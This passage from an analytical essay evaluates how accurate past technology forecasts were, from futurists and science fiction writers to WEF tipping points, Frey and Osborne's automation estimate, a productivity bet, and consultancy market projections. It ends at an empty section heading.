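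However, a sample from memory can show only that insiders sometimes forecast well, not how often. Luu argues that Yegge was not merely lucky, because his forecasts stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him. But Luu also gives a counterexample from Microsoft. Steve Ballmer, who succeeded Gates as chief executive, had information as good as his predecessors had, yet he said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. A rival of Google's had the same facts about deep learning and misjudged it for years.

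### Where the futurists went wrong

Luu attributes the failures to a few habits of reasoning. He wrote nearly all of his study before reading other people's evaluations, then found that he mostly agreed with Tetlock, who had studied a very different group of forecasters. That agreement gives his explanation some support, although he already knew which predictions had failed when he looked for the reasons.

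The most common habit was to apply one big idea to everything. Kaku believed that technologies that rely on quantum physics would replace others. He expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020 because he did not count them as quantum devices, and optical fibre to last because it uses lasers, which he did count. Dixon's big idea was the year 2000. He divided the world into "second millennial" and "third millennial" thinking, and predicted that designers would not dare to revive the fashions of the late twentieth century, but they did so within about a decade.

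Even when Dixon's predictions came true, his shallow knowledge sometimes led him to the wrong reasons, and a forecaster who is right for the wrong reason has little chance of repeating the success. He wrote that software would always have bugs, which has been true so far, but he thought new chips would arrive so fast that programmers would have to keep rewriting their code before they had fixed it. Luu, an engineer, points out that hardly any bugs arise that way. Dixon also predicted that people would back up their files online because copying a hard disk would take thousands of floppy disks. But shops already sold portable disks that held fifty times as much as a floppy, and people later chose online backup for its convenience.

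The futurists were also too certain about exponential curves. A small error in a growth rate becomes a huge error in the forecast after twenty years, and the growth may stop. Many of them took Moore's law to mean that everything good about computers would double every 18 months, and like Kurzweil they ignored the engineers' doubts. In Luu's view, an honest forecast in 2000 would have given a range of outcomes, with a lot of weight on much slower progress.

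Forecasters can predict a trend correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Dixon expected telephone lines to keep getting cheaper, which was roughly right, and concluded that most households in rich countries would have several numbers by 2005. But lower prices increase sales only if people want more of the product, and households had little use for a second landline once they turned to mobile phones, whose rapid spread Dixon had also predicted.

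Dixon made a similar mistake about telephone bills. He reasoned that as calls became cheaper, recording the time and distance of each one would cost too much relative to the call, so companies would stop doing it. Many customers did get flat rates, and Luu marked that prediction right. Yet phone companies still keep a record of each call. Dixon overlooked how little this costs in absolute terms, since a person makes only so many calls in a day and each record takes up very little storage.

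Luu borrows the term "panacea thinking" for the belief that a technology will solve every problem. In *Looking Forward* (1969), Fresco wrote that full use of computers and automation could give every American a tax-free income of $100,000 a year (about $800,000 in 2022 dollars) in return for one three-hour day of work a week over five years. He thought a crash programme could achieve this by 1979. Computers did become vastly more powerful, but many shortages aren't caused by a lack of computing. For example, America had too few construction workers for more than a decade after the 2008 housing crash, even as chips got faster.

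Pessimists made similar errors. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by saying that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. When this did not happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s", and years later he denied that he had ever made predictions. Luu looked informally at well-known pessimists and judged them no more accurate than the optimists.

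Ehrlich's revisions are also an example of the last habit, failing to learn from misses. In a 2015 book, Dixon wrote that *Futurewise* had "stood the test of time" and listed the trends he had got right, such as cheaper digital technology and growing concern for the environment. He did not mention his prediction that firms of 20 people or fewer would create most new wealth. Microsoft's executives, by contrast, wrote about their own failures, including the neglect of compatibility with older software that had doomed several large projects.

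None of these habits completely separates good forecasters from bad ones. Yegge also noticed what was becoming popular and assumed it would continue. But he knew enough about software to judge which trends would keep growing, and that is hard for an outsider to do.

### Three science fiction writers

Karnofsky wanted people who had thought about future technology but had not become famous for predicting it correctly. He searched for "the Big Three of science fiction", a phrase he remembered, and took the names that came up: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb gathered 475 files of their books, essays and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction. It searched the files for predictions about technology and marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss".

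Most of the predictions had no date. Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. If a writer's dated predictions had an average horizon of 40 years, an undated one from 1960 would be judged as a prediction for 2000. The table gives the results for predictions with horizons of 30 years or more. The last column, which Karnofsky does not report, is the share that were correct if the whole middle category counts as wrong.

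| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving those out | Share right, counting those as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov did best on a list of predictions he made in 1964 for 2014. He wrote that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a human expedition would be in planning, and that people would use telephone screens to see callers, study documents and read passages from books. Arb marked both predictions right, but marked him wrong for expecting ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke's best-known success, also from 1964, was his prediction that people would be able to reach friends anywhere on earth without knowing where they were, and do business from Bali as easily as from London. But in 1949 he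 had expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by 1983.

Most of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe ones, such as that nobody would travel in time. Karnofsky was impressed that Heinlein had expected the common cold to remain without a cure, until he found another text in which Heinlein predicted that the cold, cancer and tooth decay would all be conquered.

Arb also rated how difficult each prediction had been, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something prescient with no trend to go on. On those rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke 14 and 10, and Heinlein 1 and 16. Oddly, Asimov and Clarke scored slightly higher on these than on their predictions as a whole. They may have been better at bold predictions, but it seems at least as likely that the graders, who knew the outcomes by 2022, were readier to rate a prediction as difficult if it had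 come true. The ratings are also uncertain. For example, Arb later lowered the difficulty of Clarke's forecast about working from Bali to 3, and Karnofsky disagreed.

Arb offered $5 for every cell of its spreadsheet that it corrected as a result of criticism. Heinlein had predicted that a continent-wide radar network under an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb originally marked this right, but changed the mark to ambiguous after a reader objected that ordinary autopilots are not such a system.

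The three writers are probably better forecasters than most thoughtful people. Asimov wrote a lot of popular science and often spoke in public about the future, so he had plenty of practice at forecasting. A novelist whose imagined future soon looked absurd would also have found it harder to stay among the Big Three. Luu's futurists may owe their fame to overstatement, so an ordinary careful person might forecast better than they do but worse than the three writers.

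### Is that record "fine"?

Karnofsky was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who wanted to know how well past thinkers had predicted the future before he would trust arguments about the most important century. Karnofsky thinks the three writers were mostly guessing. They gave no probabilities and few reasons, yet two of them got nearly half of their predictions right. He argues that forecasts of transformative AI should be at least as reliable because they involve far more work, including surveys of hundreds of AI researchers and reports that took Open Philanthropy's staff thousands of hours. Even if these forecasts were only as good as Heinlein's, he thinks a modest chance of so large an event would be enough reason to prepare for it.

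He also distinguishes overconfidence from inaccuracy, which critics tend to merge. He agrees that past forecasters were overconfident, but argues that a person who states everything with certainty and is right 45% of the time still knows something. He repeatedly sees hit rates of 40% to 50%, including for the year-2000 forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. The pattern is weaker than he suggests, since two other studies he lists found 76% and 37%. He admits there is no clear benchmark for what counts as fine. Gavin Leech (2022) reports the same results for Arb in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* and is more guarded, concluding that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

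Luu objects that this grading is too lenient. Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses, which Luu counts as misses. Arb also gave full marks to passages in which Luu could find no prediction. One consisted of questions about whether computers might make professional sport dull. In another, the writer said only that something "may well" happen, and in others that an existing trend would grow. When Spicer had a language model grade one of Asimov's articles by Arb's rules, it was also generally harsher than Arb. Yet Luu accepts that the three writers would still score well above the futurists he studied after such corrections.

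Luu's more important objection is to drawing conclusions about AI forecasts from this record. Arb itself noted that the predictions were usually very vague, and a hit rate for vague predictions isn't evidence that precise ones, with dates and probabilities, are reliable. Luu also doubts that modern methods help as much as Karnofsky assumes. Stating a probability improves a forecast only if the number comes from knowledge of the subject, which he thinks was missing from the main AI forecast Karnofsky cited. Its result depended on how much computing a dollar would buy in future, which its author, who was not a chip specialist, had to estimate. The chance of transformative AI by 2100 was 34% if computers never improved again and 88% if computing were free.

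Part of this criticism was mistaken. In an early version, Luu misread the model, which made its answers seem to jump after a small change in computing costs. He corrected the passage after a reader pointed out the error, which he called fairly major. The chance actually rises gradually, from 34% to 78% as computing becomes nearly nine million times cheaper, and estimates of how far chips can improve have some basis in physics and past trends. Luu's doubt about who made the estimate still stands, but the estimate matters less than he first thought.

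Other readers questioned whether the record of past futurists bears on AI forecasts. Under a post by Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, which introduced the study to a forum for effective altruists, one commenter argued that it should barely change anyone's view of a careful analysis. He wrote that old predictions can be terrible while a knowledgeable reader can still tell whether a new one is reasonable. This is a fair point about forecasts that set out their evidence, because a reader can examine that evidence directly. It is a less convincing defence of the reader's own judgement, since Kaku also had relevant knowledge, dismissed Kurzweil's predictions as "preposterous" and was sure that his own were reasonable.

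Karnofsky's conclusion holds up against most of these objections because he needs only to show that long-range forecasts are sometimes right about things that were not obvious, and Asimov's prediction of telephone screens is enough for that. But a writer's hit rate covers dozens of predictions, from the nearly certain to the absurd, so it isn't the probability that a particular bold forecast will come true. Heinlein, for example, was right about a third of the time overall but almost never when he predicted something surprising.

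## What became of forecasts of a new industrial revolution?

Some forecasts cover the whole economy instead of single inventions. The boldest forecasters compare a new technology with the Industrial Revolution. Output per person had barely grown before about 1800, and in industrial countries it has kept growing ever since. A forecast of another industrial revolution is therefore a large claim, and nobody can check it without knowing what to measure.

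Economists usually start with productivity, or output per hour of work. They call inventions such as electricity and the computer "general-purpose technologies". Such technologies spread widely, keep improving, lead to many related inventions and add to productivity growth for years, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026). Syverson (2026) puts US productivity growth in the 2010s at about 1.5% a year. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, puts it at nearly 3% a year during the computer boom of 1995 to 2004, and at more than 2.5% for a decade or longer in earlier booms. Over ten years, growth of 1.5% a year raises output per hour by 16%, and growth of 2.5% raises it by 28%.

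Forecasts of this kind also make claims about jobs and about adoption, the share of people or firms that use a technology. These outcomes don't always move together. Smartphones spread very fast in the 2010s, while productivity grew slowly.

Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, made the best-known recent claim of a new industrial revolution in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016). He counts steam power, electricity and computers as the first three revolutions, and says that a fourth is now combining digital technology with machines and living things. Like Toffler, he stressed the speed of change. The book's claim that software is "fundamentally changing society" is too vague to score, but the book also contains specific predictions. *The 21 (plus two) “deep shifts” driving the fourth industrial revolution* reports that Schwab took 21 of these from a survey the Forum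 had published the year before, and added two.

### The tipping points of 2025

The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) reports a survey of 816 executives and experts in information and communications technology on when 21 "tipping points" would occur. A council of the Forum chose the tipping points, each meant to mark the moment when a technology became mainstream. For each one, respondents picked an answer from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or "never". The report gives the average expected year and the share of respondents who expected the event by 2025.

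The respondents worked in the industry whose success they were predicting. The head of BSA, a trade group for software companies, chaired the council, and BSA (2016) promoted the report by linking it to that year's Davos theme, "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution".

The average years also leave out everyone who answered "never". This makes little difference for most tipping points, but 30.5% of respondents said that an AI would never sit on a company's board of directors, and the published date of 2026 is the average for the rest. Counting "never" as 50 years would have moved that date to about 2038, but the Forum rejected the idea as arbitrary.

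The table scores ten of the tipping points as of the end of 2025. The outcomes are approximate, but most of the forecasts missed by so much that more exact figures wouldn't change their scores.

| Tipping point | Average expected year | Share expecting it by 2025 | Position at the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of people have unlimited free storage | 2018 | 91% | Free plans have limits, and a quarter of people are offline | Missed |
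| 10% of people wear clothes connected to the internet | 2022 | 91% | Very few do, though roughly one in fifteen wears a smartwatch | Missed |
| 5% of consumer products are 3D-printed | 2025 | 81% | Far below 1% | Missed |
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 2024 | 79% | About three-quarters | Missed |
| 10% of cars on US roads are driverless | 2026 | 78% | A few thousand robotaxis among nearly 300 million vehicles | Missed |
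| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 2025 | 75% | Auditors use AI tools, but people run and sign the audits | Missed |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 2024 | 76% | None | Missed |
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 2021 | 86% | Robots had prepared medicines at a San Francisco hospital since 2011 | Met early, read loosely |
| First government to replace its census with big data | 2023 | 83% | Denmark had counted its people from official registers in 1981 | Met early, read loosely |
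| First tax collected through a blockchain | 2023 | 73% | Ohio let businesses pay taxes in bitcoin in 2018 | Met |

(A blockchain is the shared digital record on which bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies run.)

Thirteen of the 21 tipping points set a quantity, such as a share of people or cars, and on a plain reading the world reached none of them. The most debatable is that 80% of people would have a "digital presence", which could count as met if a mobile phone number is enough. The forecast of a trillion internet-connected sensors can't really be checked, because nobody counts them.

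The other eight predicted that something would happen for the first time. Two of these clearly failed, the printed liver and an implantable mobile phone on sale to the public. The other six came true on some reading, four of them before the survey went out. For example, 64% of respondents expected that by 2025 there would be a city of more than 50,000 people without traffic lights. Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, already had none, because police officers direct traffic there by hand. The respondents surely meant a city where connected cars no longer need lights, and on that reading the prediction failed. A strict grader would count one or two of the survey's 21 predictions as correct, and a lenient one would count six or seven.

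On average, 77% of respondents expected each event by 2025. If those shares are treated as probabilities, about 16 of the 21 events should have happened. For the 13 quantities alone, the shares give a Brier score of 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The share of people who expect an event isn't quite a probability, but that can't explain so large a gap.

Simple arithmetic would have improved the forecasts. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, so 10% of the vehicles on the road equals nearly two years of sales. For driverless cars to reach that share by 2026, every new car sold from about 2024 would have had to be driverless. Respondents may have answered a question about the whole fleet while picturing the first driverless taxis, which did arrive in time.

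Extending past trends would also have worked better. The survey put internet access at 43% of the world's population in 2015, and the share had grown by about 25 percentage points in the previous ten years. The same growth over the next ten years would have brought it to about 68% by 2025. The actual figure was about 74%, so this projection was off by about 6 points and the respondents' threshold by about 16.

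The forecast of free storage went wrong in a different way. The Forum pointed out that hard disk prices had fallen about tenfold every five years and that companies were already giving storage away. But companies could choose to stop, and in 2021 Google ended its free unlimited storage for photos.

The survey's forecast was that 10% of the world's economic output would be "stored on blockchain technology" by 2027. It put the 2015 figure at 0.025%, counting the value of bitcoin. By the same rough measure, all cryptocurrencies together were worth between 2% and 3% of world output at the end of 2025, about a hundredfold increase in ten years but still only a quarter of the forecast level.

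The list of 21 tipping points also left out the decade's biggest change in software, programs that converse or write, which hundreds of millions of people were using by 2025. A score based only on the stated predictions does not count this omission.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The survey also cited the best-known academic forecast of this kind, *The Future of Employment* by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013), which estimated that about 47% of US employment was "at risk" from computers. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then described every occupation by how much it depends on abilities that were hard to automate, such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained a statistical model called a Gaussian process classifier on the 70 labelled occupations and used it to estimate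 the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70%.

The model's estimates sometimes contradicted the labels it was trained on. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, notes that the researchers labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the model gave them a 94% chance of automation. The think tank also criticises the choice of the 70 occupations. To reduce bias, Frey and Osborne picked the ones they felt most confident about, but people who agree can still make the same mistake.

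Another weakness is that the method scores each occupation as a whole. Most jobs mix tasks that a computer can do with others that it can't, and two people with the same job title may do very different tasks. In a 2016 study for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks individual workers do and put the US share at 9%.

If the scores were useful for forecasting, employment should have grown more slowly in the occupations with high scores. Two economists tested this by comparing the scores with the change in US employment in each occupation from 2013 to 2018. They describe the results in plain language in The Conversation's *Should we believe headlines*. The scores added no predictive power to an older method based only on how much of a job consists of routine tasks. Five years is a short test of a ten- or twenty-year forecast, but the ranking of occupations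 should have shown some value by then.

Total employment hasn't fallen either. The US had over 20 million more jobs in 2025 than in 2013. The clearest recent sign of harm is among young workers. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, but said the employment gap it links to AI had widened to 19% for this group. Carollo and colleagues likewise find small and mixed effects on jobs so far, and think most of the transition is still to come.

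Frey now expects less from AI than the 2013 estimate of 47% might suggest. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he argues that AI will have a smaller effect on productivity than computers and the internet did, though he does not revisit the 2013 estimate. Spreadsheets do arithmetic reliably, but AI systems can make mistakes that look right, so someone with expert knowledge has to check their work. He calls this the "verification tax". His evidence includes a field study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers by about 14%, and a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers about 19% slower on their own projects.

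The programmers in that trial used tools from early 2025, and AI has become much better at coding since then, but Frey's argument doesn't depend on that one result. If AI becomes reliable enough that firms stop checking most of its work, he will have less reason for pessimism. His position is consistent with the 2013 paper, since a machine may be able to do a job long before employers trust it to.

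### A $400 bet on productivity

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, now at Stanford, was vice-chair of the council that ran the Forum's survey. He later made a much more precise forecast in a bet with Robert Gordon, the Northwestern University economist who wrote *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in US private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029, according to the terms Andrew McAfee quotes in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. The stake is $400, but Brynjolfsson told Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) that he thinks of it as "more of a reputational bet".

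Gordon believes that recent inventions matter less than those of a century ago. He told Marketplace that smartphones and apps are minor compared with replacing horses with trucks and trains with aeroplanes, and he doubts that AI can automate enough tasks to have much effect on the whole economy. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) also attribute to him the related view that computers gave a one-time boost that had run out by 2004.

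Brynjolfsson attributes the slow growth to the time a general-purpose technology takes to raise productivity. Firms first spend money and effort on reorganising their work, which produces little that statisticians count as output, so measured productivity may dip before it rises. He calls this the J-curve. He says electricity took about 30 years to have its full effect, but he expects AI to be faster because it needs no special equipment or skills.

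Brynjolfsson is well ahead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on November 5, gives average growth of 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, including 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. With 13 quarters left, Gordon can win only if growth averages less than about 1% a year. It averaged 1.5% even in the slow period between 2007 and 2019. A recession or a data revision could still help Gordon, but the annual revision this September raised the figures for 2024 and 2025. An undated copy of Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gives Brynjolfsson a 66% chance, based on only 14 forecasters. On the latest data, his chances look better.

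The bet now looks less daring than it did at the start. Gordon had pointed out that productivity grew by only 1.1% a year in the 2010s, so growth would have to rise by more than 60% for him to lose. Syverson puts growth in that decade at 1.5%, which would have to rise by only a fifth.

Winning the bet would not prove that AI had caused an industrial revolution. The 1.8% threshold is below both the average US growth rate since 1947 and the rate so far this decade, which are each 2.2%. Growth was faster during earlier technology booms. The terms also make no reference to AI, and Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of the recent increase began before generative AI spread. McAfee reports that the economist Daniel Rock credits earlier forms of machine learning instead. Rock may be right, but he, McAfee and Brynjolfsson founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, so they have an interest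 in the answer.

Economists also disagree about whether there is any boom to explain. Frey prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. That measure grew by 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025. Fortune (2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, as saying that AI is "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". At the same time, Brynjolfsson was arguing that the take-off had become visible.

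### Did they forecast dates or only potential?

The 2015 survey asked its respondents for dates and printed them on a timeline. That makes it hard to apply the common defence that such works describe potential, or the direction of change, and shouldn't be read as dated predictions. The survey's conclusion did warn that the speed of change is hard to predict, but a company that planned for 2025 would have relied on the timeline.

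The survey got the direction of most trends right, but it deserves little credit for this. The number of people online and sales of 3D printers and connected watches were already rising in 2015, so a well-informed person had no good reason to expect them to fall.

The Forum's 2017 article on its own record, *Does Davos always get things wrong?*, has the same weakness. It lists warnings that came true, including Schwab's in 1996 about a backlash against globalisation, but does not include the number that did not.

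Frey and Osborne have a better claim to this defence. They wrote that jobs were "at risk" and left open how quickly employers would replace workers, which depends on wages, costs and regulation as well as technology. Others turned this into a prediction. ITIF (2022), a technology policy think tank, summarised the paper as estimating that technology would "likely" eliminate 47% of US jobs in the next 20 years, and called it a dystopian forecast. Frey and Osborne are not responsible for that wording, and counting lost jobs is not a fair test of their paper.

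But a claim about potential can also be wrong. Frey and Osborne treated creative intelligence as a barrier to automation, and gave mathematicians and writers less than a 5% chance of being automatable. By 2026 AI was solving famous problems in mathematics and writing fluent prose, while restaurants still employed waiters, whom they had rated far more automatable. AI has not replaced whole professions, so the low scores may yet prove right for the jobs. But the ranking was a poor guide to which kinds of work machines would be able to do first.

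The J-curve could serve as an excuse too, because even after three decades of disappointing figures a forecaster could cite electricity as a precedent and say that the benefits are still on their way. Brynjolfsson avoided this by betting on a specific number with a final date. If productivity growth had stayed at its 2010s rate, he would have lost the bet in 2029, however promising the technology still looked.

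## How accurate were consultants' technology forecasts?

Consultancies sell market forecasts that give a number and a year. These forecasts are easier to check than Toffler's predictions, though the firms often qualify them with "could" or "up to". Market-research firms and equipment makers publish similar forecasts.

### How a market forecast is built

To forecast a product's revenue, an analyst starts with everyone who might ever buy it, estimates what share of them will have bought it by a given year, and multiplies by what each will pay. Estimating that share is the hardest step. In *Winning the Landline vs Mobile Battle* (2000), Langley, Sabert and Timoni, then consultants at McKinsey, wrote that businesses want to know how many consumers will switch to a new technology, and when.

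Analysts usually forecast the spread of a new home device with an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off as the market fills up. Suppose one million of a country's 100 million households own the device, and 80 million eventually will. If the number of owners is growing at a yearly rate g at the start, a standard S-curve gives 80 ÷ (1 + 79 ÷ (1 + g)^t) million owners after t years.

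| Growth at the start | Owners after ten years at constant growth | Owners after ten years on the S-curve | Yearly sales on the S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.3 million | 8.4 million | $1.7 billion |
| 40% | 28.9 million | 21.4 million | $4.3 billion |
| 55% | 80.0 million | 40.3 million | $8.1 billion |

An analyst who assumes 40% annual growth when the true rate is 25% will forecast two and a half times the actual sales. If the analyst also overestimates the yearly payment by half, the revenue forecast will be nearly four times the actual figure. Sales of a product with only a million owners can grow 25% one year and 55% the next, so the early figures don't settle which growth rate is right.

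### The 900,000 mobile phones

The most frequently mocked consultancy forecast underestimated mobile phone use. In the usual version of the story, told in WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, AT&T hired McKinsey in 1980 to forecast the number of US mobile phone users in 2000. McKinsey predicted 900,000, the actual number was 109 million, and AT&T missed the market.

The attribution to McKinsey is weakly supported. *The Economist* told the story in *Cutting the cord* (1999), but gave 900,000 as the forecast for the whole world. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (2024), from the consulting newsletter *So What?*, also gives a world figure and calls the phones smartphones, which did not exist in the 1980s. Neither article quotes a McKinsey document.

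A better source for the figure is Covell's *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, a company history. Covell writes that in 1981 the cable-television owner Craig McCaw found the figure, a projection of US subscribers at the start of the next century, in a document that AT&T had filed with the US communications regulator. Covell does not mention McKinsey. McKinsey may have done the work behind the filing, but it is safest to describe the forecast as AT&T's.

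The forecast of 900,000 US wireless subscribers by 2000, whoever made it, was too low by a factor of more than 100. RCR Wireless News, a trade publication, reports that US carriers passed one million subscribers less than four years after the service began in October 1983. The figure for 2000 is 97 million in its later history *25 YEARS* (2008), more than 100 million in the White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology* (2000), and nearly 110 million in the Census Bureau data cited in *Wireless Broadband Changing Face of Telecom*. The carriers had fewer than 100,000 subscribers at the end of 1984, and growth of about 15% a year would have brought them to 900,000 by 2000. They actually grew about 54% a year.

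Others in the industry made forecasts that were nearly as inaccurate. Early in 1984 Donald Porter, marketing director of Telephone and Data Systems, forecast more than two million US mobile phone subscribers by the end of the century, which seemed boastful at the time, according to RCR Wireless News. A handset then cost $3,000 and weighed as much as a brick, and service cost over $100 a month. Forecasters were probably estimating demand for that product, not for the cheap, light one that replaced it.

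AT&T probably did not lose the cellular market because of the forecast alone. It gave up its cellular holdings when the government broke up the company, and it had other concerns at the time. McCaw saw the same low forecast and decided to buy licences. They then cost about $4.50 for each person in the area they covered, and by 1989 his company was paying $350 a person. AT&T bought the company in 1994 for $11.5 billion.

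### Fifty billion connected devices

The best-known overestimate concerns the "internet of things", meaning everyday objects with an internet connection. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things*, Hans Vestberg, then chief executive of the network-equipment maker Ericsson, told shareholders in 2010 that there would be 50 billion connected devices by 2020. Dave Evans of Cisco, another network-equipment maker, published the same figure a year later. Cisco (2013) firmly predicted more than 50 billion connected "things", including tyres, parking meters and cattle.

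The research firm IoT Analytics counted about 21.7 billion connected devices at the end of 2020, of which 11.7 billion were neither phones nor computers. The forecast was therefore more than twice the outcome, even when phones and computers are included. IoT M2M Council's *Why was the IoT vision so drastically wrong?* (2020) uses a lower count of about nine billion from Eseye, a company that sells device connections, which makes the error look larger.

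Evans estimated that there were 12.5 billion devices in 2010 and assumed that the number would double every five years, to 25 billion in 2015 and 50 billion in 2020. That implied growth of about 15% a year, but the actual rate from his 2010 figure was under 6%. The error was visible halfway through the forecast period, when Cisco counted only 16.3 billion devices in 2015. Cisco then forecast 26.3 billion for 2020 in *Sizes, Shapes and Screens, Oh My*, an increase of 10 billion in five years, or about 63 devices a second. In 2013 it had put the rate at 80 a second and expected it to pass 250.

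Other firms forecast the same year. Their definitions differ, so the last column is rough.

| Forecaster | Made in | Devices in 2020 | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson | 2010 | 50 billion | 2.3 |
| Cisco | 2011 | 50 billion | 2.3 |
| Morgan Stanley | 2013 | 75 billion | 3.5 |
| ABI Research | 2013 | 30 billion | 1.4 |
| ABI Research | 2014 | 40.9 billion | 1.9 |
| Gartner (without phones and computers) | 2015 | Nearly 21 billion | 1.8 |
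| Cisco | 2016 | 26.3 billion | 1.2 |

The Morgan Stanley figure and the earlier ABI figure come from RCR Wireless News' *50B IoT devices connected by 2020*, which also lists IBM's forecast of a trillion devices by 2015, about sixty times Cisco's count for that year. *The Internet of Things Will Drive Wireless Connected Devices to 40.9 Billion* (2014) shows that ABI, a market-research firm, raised its forecast by a third within about a year, which made it less accurate. Gartner, the largest of these research firms, forecast that the number would more than quadruple in five years, and The Register (2015) mocked its "magic pencil". Even so, Gartner's forecast was closer than those of the firms still quoting 50 billion.

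Cisco's last forecast was the closest, at about 20% too high. It covered only five years and started from a better count.

### McKinsey's twelve technologies

*Disruptive technologies* (2013), a report by McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, covered 12 technologies chosen from more than 100. Brynjolfsson was one of its advisers. The report estimated that the technologies would have a combined economic effect of $14 trillion to $33 trillion a year by 2025. The upper figure was about a third of the $100 trillion that economists expected the world economy to produce by then, according to *The $33-trn tech payoff* (2013), *New York Times* coverage reprinted in *Business Standard*.

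Nobody can score McKinsey's total because it includes consumer surplus, the benefit that buyers get beyond what they pay, which no statistical office measures for the world. In a note to its estimates, McKinsey also warned that it had not adjusted them for risk or probability. It was less careful in *The disruptive dozen* (2013), an article about the report for a wider audience, which said the technologies' impact "will reach" $14–33 trillion.

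McKinsey estimated that solar and wind power could grow from 2% of the world's electricity to 16% by 2025. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), by the energy think tank Ember, puts solar output in 2025 at 2,778 terawatt-hours, just enough to overtake wind for the first time. World demand was 31,779 terawatt-hours, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026), so solar and wind together supplied about 17%.

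This is a very good forecast for twelve years ahead, and neither simple baseline would have come close. A forecast of no change would have put wind and solar at 2% or 3% of the world's electricity in 2025, and one that extended their recent output growth of nearly 30% a year would have put them at about half.

McKinsey was much less accurate about self-driving vehicles. It estimated that their impact would be worth $200 billion to $1.9 trillion a year by 2025 and that they could save 30,000 to 150,000 lives annually. Robotaxis numbered only in the low thousands by then, too few to reach even the low end of either range.

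The automation of knowledge work is harder to judge. McKinsey ranked it second in value among the twelve technologies, at $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion a year, which it equated to the output of 110 million to 140 million full-time workers. Software that could write, analyse and program did arrive by 2025, which few people foresaw in 2013, and McKinsey deserves credit for taking the idea seriously. But by then companies had only begun to use it for whole jobs, and there was no sign in the productivity figures of gains on that scale.

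### The metaverse and the end of search

The metaverse was meant to be a shared virtual world where people would work, shop and socialise. Gartner (2022) predicted in February that by 2026, 25% of people, or about two billion, would spend at least an hour a day there, and 30% of the world's organisations would have products ready for it. Gartner's definition was broad enough to allow access from any device, from a tablet to a headset, but it required a lasting shared space and a virtual economy.

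Roblox, the online game platform that may come closest to a metaverse, had about 150 million daily users in late 2025. Even with similar games added, the total is far short of the two billion that Gartner's forecast required, so the forecast failed. The total could approach two billion only if it included ordinary online games and video calls. Gartner had good evidence against the forecast at the time. In a survey that Gartner (2022) published nine days after the forecast, 35% of 324 American consumers had never heard of the metaverse, and only 6% felt able to explain it. Its analysts warned companies to temper short-term expectations, and the original announcement also cautioned against investing heavily in any one metaverse.

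In *Value creation in the metaverse* (2022), McKinsey estimated that the metaverse could generate up to $5 trillion by 2030, including $2 trillion to $2.6 trillion from online shopping. Worldwide online retail sales were a little over $6 trillion in 2025, so for McKinsey to be right, shoppers would have to move roughly a third of that spending into virtual worlds within five years. Meta, which renamed itself after the metaverse in 2021, has since cut the staff working on it. The forecast looks almost certain to miss, although "up to $5 trillion" technically covers any smaller amount.

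Gartner's other forecast for 2026, made in February 2024, was that search-engine volume would fall by 25% as people turned to AI chatbots. Chatbot use has grown enormously, but Google was still reporting growth in total searches in May 2025, so a 25% fall by the end of 2026 looks very unlikely. However, Gartner's forecast was for "traditional" search, and Google now places AI-written answers above many of its results. A grader who excluded those searches might reach a different verdict.

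In 2011 Gartner predicted that Windows Phone would run on 19.5% of the smartphones sold in 2015, ahead of Apple's iPhone at 17.2%. Apple's share was close to that, but Windows Phone's was only about 2%. Gartner had expected Nokia, then the largest phone maker, to bring its customers to Microsoft's software, but most of them bought Android phones instead.

### Does the hype cycle describe real technologies?

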